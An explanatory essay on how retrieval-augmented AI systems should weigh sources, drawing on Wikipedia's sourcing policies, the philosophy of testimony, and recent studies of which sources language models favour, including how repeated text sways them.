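# How AI systems that search for sources should weigh them: lessons from Wikipedia and the philosophy of testimony

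## Background: retrieval systems and Wikipedia's rules of evidence

A retrieval system is an AI system that searches for documents and writes its answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web, as do Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A language model without retrieval answers from patterns fixed during its training, which may be out of date and which nobody can trace to a particular document. Retrieval gives users pages they can check, but the pages differ in quality and some contradict each other, so the system needs a way to decide which to rely on.

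Philosophers have long asked when a source (the author, publication, organization or website behind a document) deserves belief. They discuss this under the heading of testimony, meaning any statement offered to others as true. The volunteers who write Wikipedia have faced the same question in practice for more than two decades and have written down their rules.

### From question to cited answer

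*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical retrieval pipeline in seven stages, the first of which takes place before any user asks a question. Software collects raw material such as web pages and PDFs, converts it to clean text and cuts the text into chunks, short passages that overlap slightly to preserve context. It stores the chunks in a searchable index, along with metadata such as headings, dates and authorship. A more capable index holds each chunk in two forms. One is for word-matching methods such as BM25, which scores a chunk by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The other is an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

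Indexing already favours some sources over others, and no later step can recover a document that the index lacks. The operator may leave a website out, or the website may block crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research that found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites carrying misinformation do. An index can therefore get worse without anyone having judged a source. Similarly, if the software discards metadata such as the author's name, no later rule can use it.

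When a question arrives, the system turns it into one or more search queries. The wording of a query can affect which sources it finds. For example, a query that names a health agency will tend to bring up that agency's pages. The system may also answer without searching. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 8.8% of the answers had no citations. Perplexity averaged about eight sources per answer in that audit, but in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which examined how pages and brands come to be cited, it cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Different questions may explain part of the gap. The method of access may also matter, since these products can behave differently through a programming interface than on their own websites. A system may have searched even if its answer has no citations,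 but the reader then has no sources to check.

Next comes the search itself. The system computes an embedding for the query and measures how close it lies to the embedding of each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the two lists of numbers, and the score approaches 1 as their directions get closer. Many systems combine this score with word matching, which is called hybrid retrieval.

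The formula has two inputs, the text of the question and the text of the chunk, and no term for the source. If a user asks whether a broken wrist can heal without a cast, a forum post that opens with almost those words will probably score very well. A hospital guideline on "immobilisation of stable distal radius fractures" may score worse, although it is much better evidence. If the hospital and the anonymous poster had published the same sentence, the two chunks would get identical scores. Adding the hospital's name to the chunk would change its embedding, but only by adding to its subject matter, which helps with questions about that hospital.

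*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes the standard pipeline as one that ranks documents by similarity of meaning and ignores where they come from. Assistants that search the open web are a partial exception, because a web search engine may already favour some sites over others. Google's AI Overviews, for example, use a version of its Gemini model alongside Google's ordinary ranking software. Even so, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that 29.8% of the web domains cited in the Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The Overviews therefore involve some further selection, and Google has not published the criteria for it.

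Search usually returns more chunks than the model can use well, so many pipelines add a reranker, a second, slower model that processes the question together with each chunk and scores the pair. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes rerankers of this type as more precise than comparing embeddings. Because a reranker processes the full text of the chunk, it can in principle respond to signs of quality in the text, or to imitations of them. Developers can also add an explicit term for the source to the reranker's score.

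The order of sources after reranking matters a great deal because those below a cutoff never reach the model that writes the answer. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) saved the top twenty chunks for later analysis but passed only the top five to the model. With such a cutoff, a slight change in a source's score can decide whether the model receives its evidence.

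The system then adds the surviving passages to the model's input, ideally with their source, web address and date. The developer can include or omit these labels, reorder the passages, or add an instruction to prefer official bodies. The model then generates an answer, which may follow one passage, combine several, or fall back on what the model learned in training. Finally, the platform adds citations, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines as references to web addresses that the platform identifies as supporting the response. The platform makes this identification itself and can get it wrong.

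Xu and colleagues measured how often the claims in Google's AI Overviews are unsupported by the pages they cite. They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 individual claims, and compared each claim with its cited pages. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve, though some of these may have had support that the software missed. The quality of the sources was largely unrelated to how accurately the Overviews reported them. Weighting sources well therefore can't prevent every error, since a system may select an excellent page and still misreport it.

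### Who runs Wikipedia

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia in 2001. It now has editions in well over 300 languages, each with its own community and rules. The rules described here are those of the English edition. Almost anyone may edit most articles. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the site has no advertising and relies on donations and largely volunteer editors. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, raises money and handles legal matters, but it rarely intervenes in articles and leaves the rules about sources to the volunteers.

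Some of those volunteers are administrators, experienced editors whom the community trusts to delete pages, lock them against changes and block users. But an administrator's opinion counts no more than anyone else's in an argument about what an article should contain. Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to decide which newspapers are trustworthy, so editors debate this on talk pages, the public discussion pages attached to articles. The software keeps earlier versions of the text, which anyone can compare.

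Most of the people in these arguments are strangers writing under pseudonyms. If one claims to be a professor of medicine, the others have no good way to check, so editors can't settle an argument by appealing to personal knowledge. They can appeal instead to Wikipedia's three core content policies.

### The three core content policies

The first is verifiability. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that what an article contains comes from a reliable source. "Even if you are sure something is true", it must have been published in a reliable source before you can add it. Whoever adds or restores material bears the burden of proof, and meets it with an inline citation, a reference attached to the statement itself. The cited source must be one that "directly supports" the statement, which means that the information is explicitly present there. Inline citations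 are required for quotations, contentious material about living people, and anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. For other material, such as the statement that Paris is the capital of France, it is enough that a source exists, even if the article doesn't cite it.

Wikipedia editors look for sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, on the principle that the more a publisher scrutinizes facts and arguments, the more reliable the result. They use "source" to mean four things: the work itself, its author, the publication it appeared in, and the publisher. All four can affect reliability, meaning how often a source's claims on a given kind of question are true. A retrieval system that records only a web domain identifies the publication and publisher roughly at best. Editors also keep a public table of ratings, the perennial sources list, for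 newspapers, websites and other outlets that come up repeatedly.

Wikipedia sets a higher standard of evidence for exceptional claims, which need several high-quality sources. Editors treat it as a warning sign when mainstream outlets have not covered a surprising and important claim. A footnote to this rule quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence.

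The second policy, neutral point of view, governs how editors handle disagreements between reliable sources. Editors must represent the significant views fairly and in rough proportion to their prominence in those sources, a requirement known as due weight. In a live dispute, they attribute each view to the people who hold it instead of picking a winner, writing that Smith argues one thing and Jones another, with a citation for each. Editors cannot set this policy aside by consensus.

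The third is Wikipedia's no original research policy. It excludes facts and ideas that no reliable source has published. It also excludes what editors call synthesis, which is joining material from different sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. The policy page illustrates this with two facts about the United Nations, that its stated objective is to maintain peace and that the world has seen 160 wars since its creation. Joining them with "but" implies that the organisation has failed, while writing that there have been "only" 160 wars implies that it has succeeded. Both facts have good sources, but either conclusion would be the editor's own. The policy exempts simple arithmetic.

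### How far the comparison holds

An encyclopedia editor and a retrieval system both produce text for strangers who mostly will not check it, and authorship alone gives those readers little reason to believe it. A pseudonymous editor has no standing that would justify trusting an unsupported statement, and a language model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Readers' confidence should therefore rest on the sources and on an honest report of them. Xu and colleagues used software to compare tens of thousands of claims with the pages cited for them, which is close to applying the "directly supports" test.

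Retrieval systems also use Wikipedia heavily. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, it was the most cited domain across the four assistants. It received 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 domains, which together received 23.8% of all citations, so its share of the total was about 3.6%. That is a large share for one domain, given that 59.1% of the domains received only one citation. Citation counts also leave out whatever the models learned from Wikipedia's text during training. Wikipedia does not allow its editors to cite its own articles as sources, because the content is user-generated. Editors must confirm that an article's references support the statement and cite those references directly. An assistant held to the same standard would use a Wikipedia article to find references and would open them before relying on the article.

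Human traffic to Wikipedia fell 8% during 2025 while bot activity rose 50%, according to Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes its loss of readers to chatbots and search summaries, and fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors. If that is right, retrieval systems are reducing the pool of editors whose judgement they rely on. Errors in Wikipedia also pass into the systems that use it. In Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, Alex Lum, an Australian who has edited for more than 20 years, says that supplying text to search engines, voice assistants and AI models is a "pretty big responsibility". English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles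 on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* describes exceptions for refining one's own writing and for help with translation, both under human supervision.

The most obvious limit to the comparison between Wikipedia and retrieval systems is time. Editors can spend weeks on one disputed sentence, but a retrieval system usually composes its answer in seconds, so it cannot hold a discussion for each question. It can apply the results of people's earlier discussions or have a model assess the sources as it answers.

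Mistakes are harder to catch in an AI assistant's answer than in a Wikipedia article. Everyone reads the same Wikipedia article, so any knowledgeable reader may find and fix an error. An assistant's answer varies with the user, the wording and the day, and often its only reader is the person who asked, who presumably did not know the answer. There is no public talk page for objections, and nobody bears the burden of proof that falls on a Wikipedia editor who restores a challenged sentence. There is also no public record of earlier versions, so Xu and colleagues needed a 40-day crawl to collect the kind of information that Wikipedia makes public in its page histories.

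Wikipedia's rules are also a poor fit for some of the assistants' work. People ask which of two treatments suits their circumstances, or how a new tariff will affect a particular small business, and very likely no one has published the answer. A strict ban on synthesis would rule out much of what makes a retrieval system useful. A workable substitute would let the system draw the inference, provided it marked the conclusion as its own and cited the premises separately.

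Editors can also decline to cover a topic, which an assistant does less readily. Under Wikipedia's rules, a topic with no reliable, independent sources should have no article. Google does withhold its Overviews from many queries. Xu and colleagues saw one on only 13.7% of the searches they ran, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

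## Testimony and authority: what entitles a source to be believed

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from other people's word. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), David Hume, whom Wikipedia's editors quote on proportioning belief to evidence, thought no kind of reasoning was more useful than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers largely agree that testimony can give knowledge but disagree about when it does. A retrieval system that relies on a page without independently checking its claims treats the source as an authority, so it needs a reason to do so.

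### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Hume held that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this reductionism, since it reduces testimony to other ways of knowing. The argument has three steps. I perceive that a speaker said something, I remember that such statements have usually turned out true, and I infer that this one is probably true as well. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, gives the exact principle. A hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions hold:

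- The hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony.
- The hearer has no undefeated reason to think the statement false or unlikely to be true.

Global reductionism requires hearers to have positive reasons for trusting testimony as a whole. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect such reasons. I may need Bill's word to check what Alice told me, and Carly's to check Bill's. Very few people have the time to verify much history or biology themselves. Testimony as a whole may not even have a meaningful level of reliability, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, therefore requires reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Her main concern is gullibility. If hearers needed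 no such reasons, they could justifiably believe a random blogger just because they knew nothing against him.

Critics reply that local reductionism rules out too much. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without checking their parents' track record, and a traveller in a new country can reasonably believe a stranger's directions to the hotel.

Anti-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt. Reid argues that we trust perception without first proving it reliable. He claims that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker deserves no trust. He concludes that whatever entitles us to rely on perception also entitles us to rely on testimony. Opponents answer with cases such as a notebook that aliens drop on the street, written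 in what looks like English. They argue that the finder has no reason to doubt its contents but would still be irrational to believe them.

An unfamiliar web page resembles that notebook more than it resembles the stranger giving directions. Reid's claim about truthfulness concerns people talking to each other, whereas a page may be one of thousands that a company generated because each cost almost nothing. If every page starts with some credibility, anyone who can publish in bulk can gain more of it by adding pages. Anti-reductionists can reply that the presumption gives way to reasons for doubt, and some of them require hearers to stay alert for such reasons. But a retrieval system that receives five short passages and their web addresses has little evidence in which to find them. The low cost of publishing is also a reason to doubt any unknown page. Once a system takes that into account,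 the presumption makes little difference on the open web, and anti-reductionism leads to much the same caution as reductionism.

Reductionism has a different problem here, because it requires reasons that do not rest on testimony, and a language model that learns mostly from text can hardly ever supply them. It can do a sum, run a program or check a proof, but it cannot visit the hospital whose guideline it quotes. A workable rule would also accept reasons that come from other sources, provided the publisher of the page does not control them. For example, the model could rely on a government register of hospitals but not on the hospital's own "About us" page. An adversary would then have to corrupt the register too. The rule could require less where the source plainly knows the answer and would lose by lying, such as a shop stating its opening hours.

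### The novice and the two experts

Neither position settles what to do when two apparent experts contradict each other. Presuming that both are credible doesn't entitle anyone to believe both. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, who has no usable opinions of her own in the field, could justifiably trust one expert over the other.

Goldman first distinguishes experts from reputed experts. An expert has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, many more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions with them. A reputed expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Links, mentions and citations measure reputation directly and expertise only indirectly. Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of them by "meta-experts", signs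 of their interests or biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments give a human novice limited help, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still judge how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because a well-coached witness has them too. Language models are much better than human novices at following the arguments, since they can handle the vocabulary of most fields and can often find a gap in a derivation. They are worse placed to judge how experts argue, because they usually see only finished text, and anyone can now use software to write polished text on either side of a question.

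To see whether sources agree, a retrieval system can collect a hundred opinions in the time a person takes to read two. But Goldman proves that a follower who would repeat his guru's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, and the pages a system retrieves seldom reveal who copied whom.

Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees, licences and professional ratings. A system can check registers and rating lists far faster than a person can, if its developer has built in that step. Otherwise it may take an author's biography at face value, though the biography is more testimony from the same source.

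A source's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Part of this gap may exist because companies chose to fund studies of more promising drugs, so it justifies giving company-sponsored work less weight, but not ignoring it. A model can search for funding statements and owners more thoroughly than most readers would, but neither can easily detect a bias that a whole field shares.

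Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. He argues that laypeople can check an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. In 2001 only specialists could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner can confirm a mechanic's diagnosis when the repaired car starts. Experts verified in this way can then train or vouch for others, which extends trust to people whose own records nobody has checked.

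Machines could improve most on human novices in checking track records. Software could compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened, though it would have to do this and store the scores before the user asks a question. The method works poorly for subjects such as ancient history, where the answer may never become easy to check.

### Whether an authority's word replaces other reasons

A system that has identified an expert source must decide whether the other pages it retrieved, and whatever the model learned in training, still count. Lackey (2018) contrasts two views in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Linda Zagzebski, who adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's word replaces one's other reasons. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing his hurry against the risk of a fine, though he knows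 about both. Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else.

Raz argues from error rates that a layperson should replace her own judgment with an authority's. A layperson who is wrong more often than an authority might form her own opinion, give the authority's opinion extra weight, and still sometimes overrule it. She then errs at the authority's rate when she follows it and at her own higher rate when she overrules it, so she can do as well as the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green in 75% of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

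Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, an authority is right 90% of the time, a layperson is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the authority is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the layperson is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When they disagree, the authority is therefore right 27 times out of 34, or about 79% of the time. Someone who weighs both opinions correctly will side with the authority in every disagreement, as Raz recommends, but with 79% confidence instead of 90%. When the two agree, that confidence rises to about 95%. Raz's argument therefore counts against overrating one's own opinion, but not against taking it into account.

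Lackey objects that deference can go badly wrong. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she will do better by believing her community than by thinking for herself, because the community shaped the beliefs she judges with. (A model trained on slanted text could overrate sources with the same slant for a similar reason.) Lackey also imagines a trusted pastor who tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all their other evidence, they have no grounds left for rejecting it.

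Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower form of replacement, in which an expert's word replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. The layperson can still rely on general reasons, such as a plain contradiction or the disagreement of other experts. Grundmann also warns against rejecting claims just because they seem absurd. For example, if you add 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, it will be long enough to sit about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people find this incredible, but dividing 12 by 2π confirms it.

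If a typing error on a hospital page turns a dose of 4 tablets into 4,000, a system that lets the page replace all its other evidence will repeat the error. Grundmann's version can avoid the error if other medical sources disagree with the page, but relying on them brings back much of the evidence the page was meant to replace. It is safer to add the page to the other evidence, as long as the model gives its own opinion little weight against a source with a better record. Some of what the model learned in training will be out of date, so a current guideline should usually override it.

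### Judging the argument instead of the source

Some people think a system should ignore sources and assess only what they say. A statement is true or false whoever makes it, and a valid proof is still valid when a stranger posts it on a forum. Reputations lag behind the facts, favour institutions over unknown people who happen to be right, and can be abused by whoever controls the ratings. Goldman's novice had to rely on signs of expertise because she couldn't follow the experts' reasoning, but a capable language model often can. Ross, in *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia*, describes a similar philosophical view, in which hearers scrutinize the testimony, not the testifier, by comparing it with other sources and with their large stock of background beliefs.

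The case is convincing for mathematics and for code that the system can run. Elsewhere, most arguments contain premises that reasoning alone cannot check. If a paper says "The trial enrolled 400 patients and 30 of them relapsed", the system cannot reason its way to whether this is an honest report or a fabrication, because a careful fabricator will make the numbers consistent. Even if the argument is flawless, its conclusion is only as reliable as the report of the trial.

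Checking claims against background beliefs also works less well as the proportion of false claims grows. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, imagines a sense of plausibility that accepts every true claim and rejects 95% of false ones. If 90 of 100 claims are false, it accepts all 10 true ones and an average of 4.5 false ones, so nearly a third of what it accepts is false. If 99 are false, the same test accepts one true claim and about five false ones. Since cheap publishing lets anyone add plausible falsehoods, a system has to consider where claims come from, however well it reasons. It can evaluate an argument's inferences directly and use information about the source to evaluate the premises.

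### Who testifies in a Wikipedia article

All this assumes that a page has an identifiable source. A Wikipedia article may have hundreds of authors, most of them pseudonymous, and perhaps none who would vouch for the whole text. In *Group testimony*, Tollefsen (2007) argues that a group can itself testify. Her standard example, which *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* retells, is a United Nations commission whose members each studied the population of a different region. Their joint report contained a claim about all the regions together that no member had believed or had evidence for until the report came out. Tollefsen denies that groups deserve the automatic trust that anti-reductionists extend to individuals. She argues that hearers need grounds for trusting a group, and can find them by monitoring the group instead of its members.

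Tollefsen (2009) asks in *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* whether Wikipedia is such a group. According to Ross, she concludes that a mature article, which reflects the consensus of many editors and the community's norms, may count as group testimony, while other articles are just the testimony of their main authors. She calls Wikipedia "an immature epistemic agent" whose claims need scrutiny, as a child's do. The philosopher K. Brad Wray objects that Wikipedia's editors face few consequences for mistakes, whereas scientists have reputations to protect.

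Magnus examines how readers could carry out this scrutiny, and finds that Wikipedia frustrates all five of the usual checks to some degree:

- **Authority.** The articles vary too much for the site's name to vouch for them. Magnus compares "claims made in Wikipedia" to "claims made in New York", as opposed to claims made in the *New York Times*.
- **Style.** Clumsy writing normally warns readers that an author may not know the subject. On Wikipedia, volunteers fix the grammar and formatting without necessarily checking the facts, so the warning disappears and the error stays.
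- **Plausible content.** Editors have already removed the absurd falsehoods, which leaves the believable ones.
- **Calibration.** A reader may check the facts she knows and trust the rest if those are right. But other readers know the same facts and have probably corrected them already.
- **Comparison with other sites.** Many of them copied from Wikipedia.

Magnus also inserted 28 small falsehoods into biographies of philosophers. Editors removed or flagged 10 of them within 48 hours, after which he removed the rest himself. This was a small test on one topic in the late 2000s, so it is weak evidence about correction rates today. His point about style has become more important, because language models now polish any text the way Wikipedia's copyeditors polished clumsy articles. Good prose anywhere on the web is therefore weaker evidence of an author's knowledge than it used to be.

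Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, accepts that readers can't assess the editors' knowledge. She also rejects the "wisdom of crowds" as a reason for trust, because an article at any moment is whatever the last editor left there. She doesn't think Wikipedia's record was good enough to justify trust by experience either. She trusts it because its editors visibly write policies, patrol for vandalism and argue at length over details, all unpaid, which in her view shows a commitment to informing readers. On this view, a banner warning that an article lacks sources lowers confidence in that article but raises confidence in the community, because somebody cared enough to put it there.

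Effort is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Effort is also easier to imitate than it was when Goodwin wrote, because software can now produce policy pages and discussions too. Her argument is a better reason to consult Wikipedia than to believe a particular sentence in it.

The answer is simpler for individual sentences. Reagle, in *Can you trust the Wikipedia?*, writes that the encyclopedia is "only as trustworthy as its links". When an article cites a medical journal for a fact, the journal is the testifier and the editors pass on its word. But the editors testify for themselves when they select and balance the material, such as by giving one theory five paragraphs and its rival one sentence. No cited source vouches for that judgement, much as no member of the UN commission could vouch for the combined claim. A retrieval system should therefore treat the overall balance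 of a mature article as the testimony of a group whose procedures it can inspect.

### Whether an AI answer is testimony

AI systems also produce statements that people believe, some of them on pages that other retrieval systems later find. Whether these statements count as testimony depends partly on the definition. Coady requires that the speaker offer the statement as evidence and have the relevant competence, authority or credentials. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents Lackey's broader account, which also counts any act of communication that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying the information. Her account still requires an act of communication, and it leaves open whether software can perform one.

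*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine cannot assert anything. Asserting is an act, and only a moral agent, who can answer for what they say, can take part in giving and evaluating reasons. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it responsible for its statements either. For a system to assert something, *AI assertion* requires that its outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. Language models that have had no fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, fail the first requirement. According to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, other philosophers go further and class AI output as "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for its truth. That label fits a retrieval system less well if its developers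 have trained it to match its sources.

On the other side, *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea of AI testimony and argues that we don't need the weaker category of "quasi-testimony" proposed by the philosopher Ori Freiman. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* takes a middle position, recommending that we model AI systems as if they were human testifiers without claiming that they are.

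The arguments from responsibility do not show that AI answers are unreliable. A thermometer asserts nothing, yet people learn the temperature from it because someone has tested it. Users could trust an AI system in the same way, based on its measured accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind by comparing Google's AI Overviews with their cited pages, which measured whether the answers were faithful to their sources but not whether they were true. However, average accuracy over thousands of questions is weak evidence about the answer to a single unusual one, and if that answer is wrong, there may be nobody accountable for it.

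When a retrieval system finds AI-written text, it should look for a person or organization that has put its name to the text and would lose something if the text were false. A hospital that reviews and publishes a machine-drafted leaflet, for example, has made the leaflet its own testimony. If an unreviewed page has no such backer and comes from a model whose accuracy nobody has measured, the system should open the sources the page cites and rely only on those.

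## Credibility: which sources language models favour now

Credibility is how believable a source appears to its reader, whether or not the source is reliable. A polished clinic website with invented statistics is credible but unreliable, while a retired engineer's badly formatted page about one type of pump may be reliable but look unconvincing. When retrieved pages conflict and nobody has given the model a rule for choosing between them, it can base its answer on the page that seems most believable.

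Researchers can measure how much credibility a model gives a source without knowing which source is right. They attach a source's name to a statement, keep everything else the same, and record how the model's output changes. They call a consistent change a source preference. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that a model has wishes or opinions.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence that contained the correct answer. One version credited the evidence to a reputable, authoritative source and another to an anonymous post or a private individual. The models stated higher confidence when the source was reputable, but their answers were not always more accurate. Greater confidence in a reputable source is a sensible general policy, although in this test both versions contained the correct answer, so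 the label mostly changed how confident the models sounded.

### Relevance counted for more than signs of quality

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports an early experiment that gave models only the text of sources, without their names or addresses. The text came from real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model had to answer each question using only two paragraphs, one arguing for "yes" and one for "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all now several generations old.

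The researchers then had another language model edit the paragraphs. Some edits added features that make text more credible to people, such as scientific references, extra information or a neutral tone. These edits had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with a control edit that appended "Thanks for reading!" Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they only added an opening line to say the text was about that question.

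The models were not necessarily wrong to ignore the added references, since a reference that software has pasted in proves little. Their preference for relevant passages is harder to defend, because a retrieval system has already selected those passages for their similarity to the question. A model that then favours the most similar passage counts the same property twice, and similarity is not evidence that a passage is true.

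### Governments, then newspapers, then individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put the names of sources back and removed everything else that might sway a model. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in a single fact, such as a person's nationality. Both values were equally plausible, and because the entities were fictional, neither value was correct and no model could have learned an answer in training. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals, and social media users with handles like those that Reddit suggests.

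They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model had to choose between answer A and answer B. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to A, first without sources and then with them:

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

A model might give answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.75 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its source preference is then +0.20, or 20 percentage points in the agency's favour. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias towards answer A itself. The researchers also ran every conflict in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position in the prompt.

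All 13 models favoured a statement with a source over one without. In their combined ranking, governments came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Every model also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title, a person's age or gender, and a newspaper's closeness to the subject had only weak effects.

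This order is defensible as a rough guide to reliability for finding someone's date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record. It would be a poor guide when the government has an interest in the answer, or when one individual knows more than any institution. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

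When two unnamed sources contradict each other about an invented person, the correct response is that nobody can tell. A repeat of the test therefore added a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources, but three Qwen models and the largest Llama gave it between 30% and 59%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the OLMo model with 32 billion parameters gave it 0.2%.

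### Repetition can reverse the order

The same study then compared one government table with social media users, the least favoured kind of source, in three arrangements. The figures below are average shifts across the models, in percentage points, relative to the same comparison without the extra user or the repeat.

| Evidence set against the government table | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each credited to a different user | 33.90 |
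| One table credited to both users | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables, both credited to the same user | 30.04 |

The first two arrangements contain the same evidence: two users who agree. Yet the models sided with the users when the table appeared twice and with the government when it appeared once. In the last arrangement, a single user repeats himself. This adds no evidence, because a second copy is no check on errors in the first, but all the models still sided with him. Repeated text swayed the models, and the number of people behind it made little difference. Repeating a statement with no source was usually enough to make the models prefer it to a sourced one.

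A retrieval system can easily give a model the same claim several times by accident, for example when three of five retrieved passages are copies of one press release. Someone who wants that effect can produce the copies deliberately.

The researchers told the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility, and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order.

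Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and kept a frozen copy of it as a "teacher". They trained a "student" version to give the same probabilities as the teacher had given without any repetition, by minimizing

L = 0.2 × D(t(U) ‖ s(U)) + 0.8 × D(t(U) ‖ s(R))

Here t and s are the teacher's and the student's answer probabilities, U is a conflict without repetition, R is the same conflict with one table repeated, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour close to the teacher's. The second penalizes the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

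The researchers combined this training with a prompt to consider the sources, and tested the result on kinds of source that the training had left out. Repeating an unsourced statement against a government one moved the original model by 45.9 points, but moved the trained and prompted model by only 9.55. When nothing was repeated, however, the model's preference for the government over no source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Its small preference for governments over social media users grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

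These results come from an artificial test. The models chose a letter without reasoning first, the facts were invented, and the evidence came in tidy tables. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and are well behind today's best. The researchers tried the remedy on only one of them. Deleting duplicate tables would also have solved the problem here, but on the real web copies often paraphrase the original, and a filter that removed every matching statement would also discard real confirmation from separate witnesses.

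### Familiar brands

Invented sources show how models treat types of source, but retrieval systems encounter real sources with reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small, on real news outlets, academic publications and online shops. The researchers gave a model two items with the same meaning, credited to different sources, and asked which was better, for example which news story met higher journalistic standards. Consistent choices could come only from the sources' names. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another.

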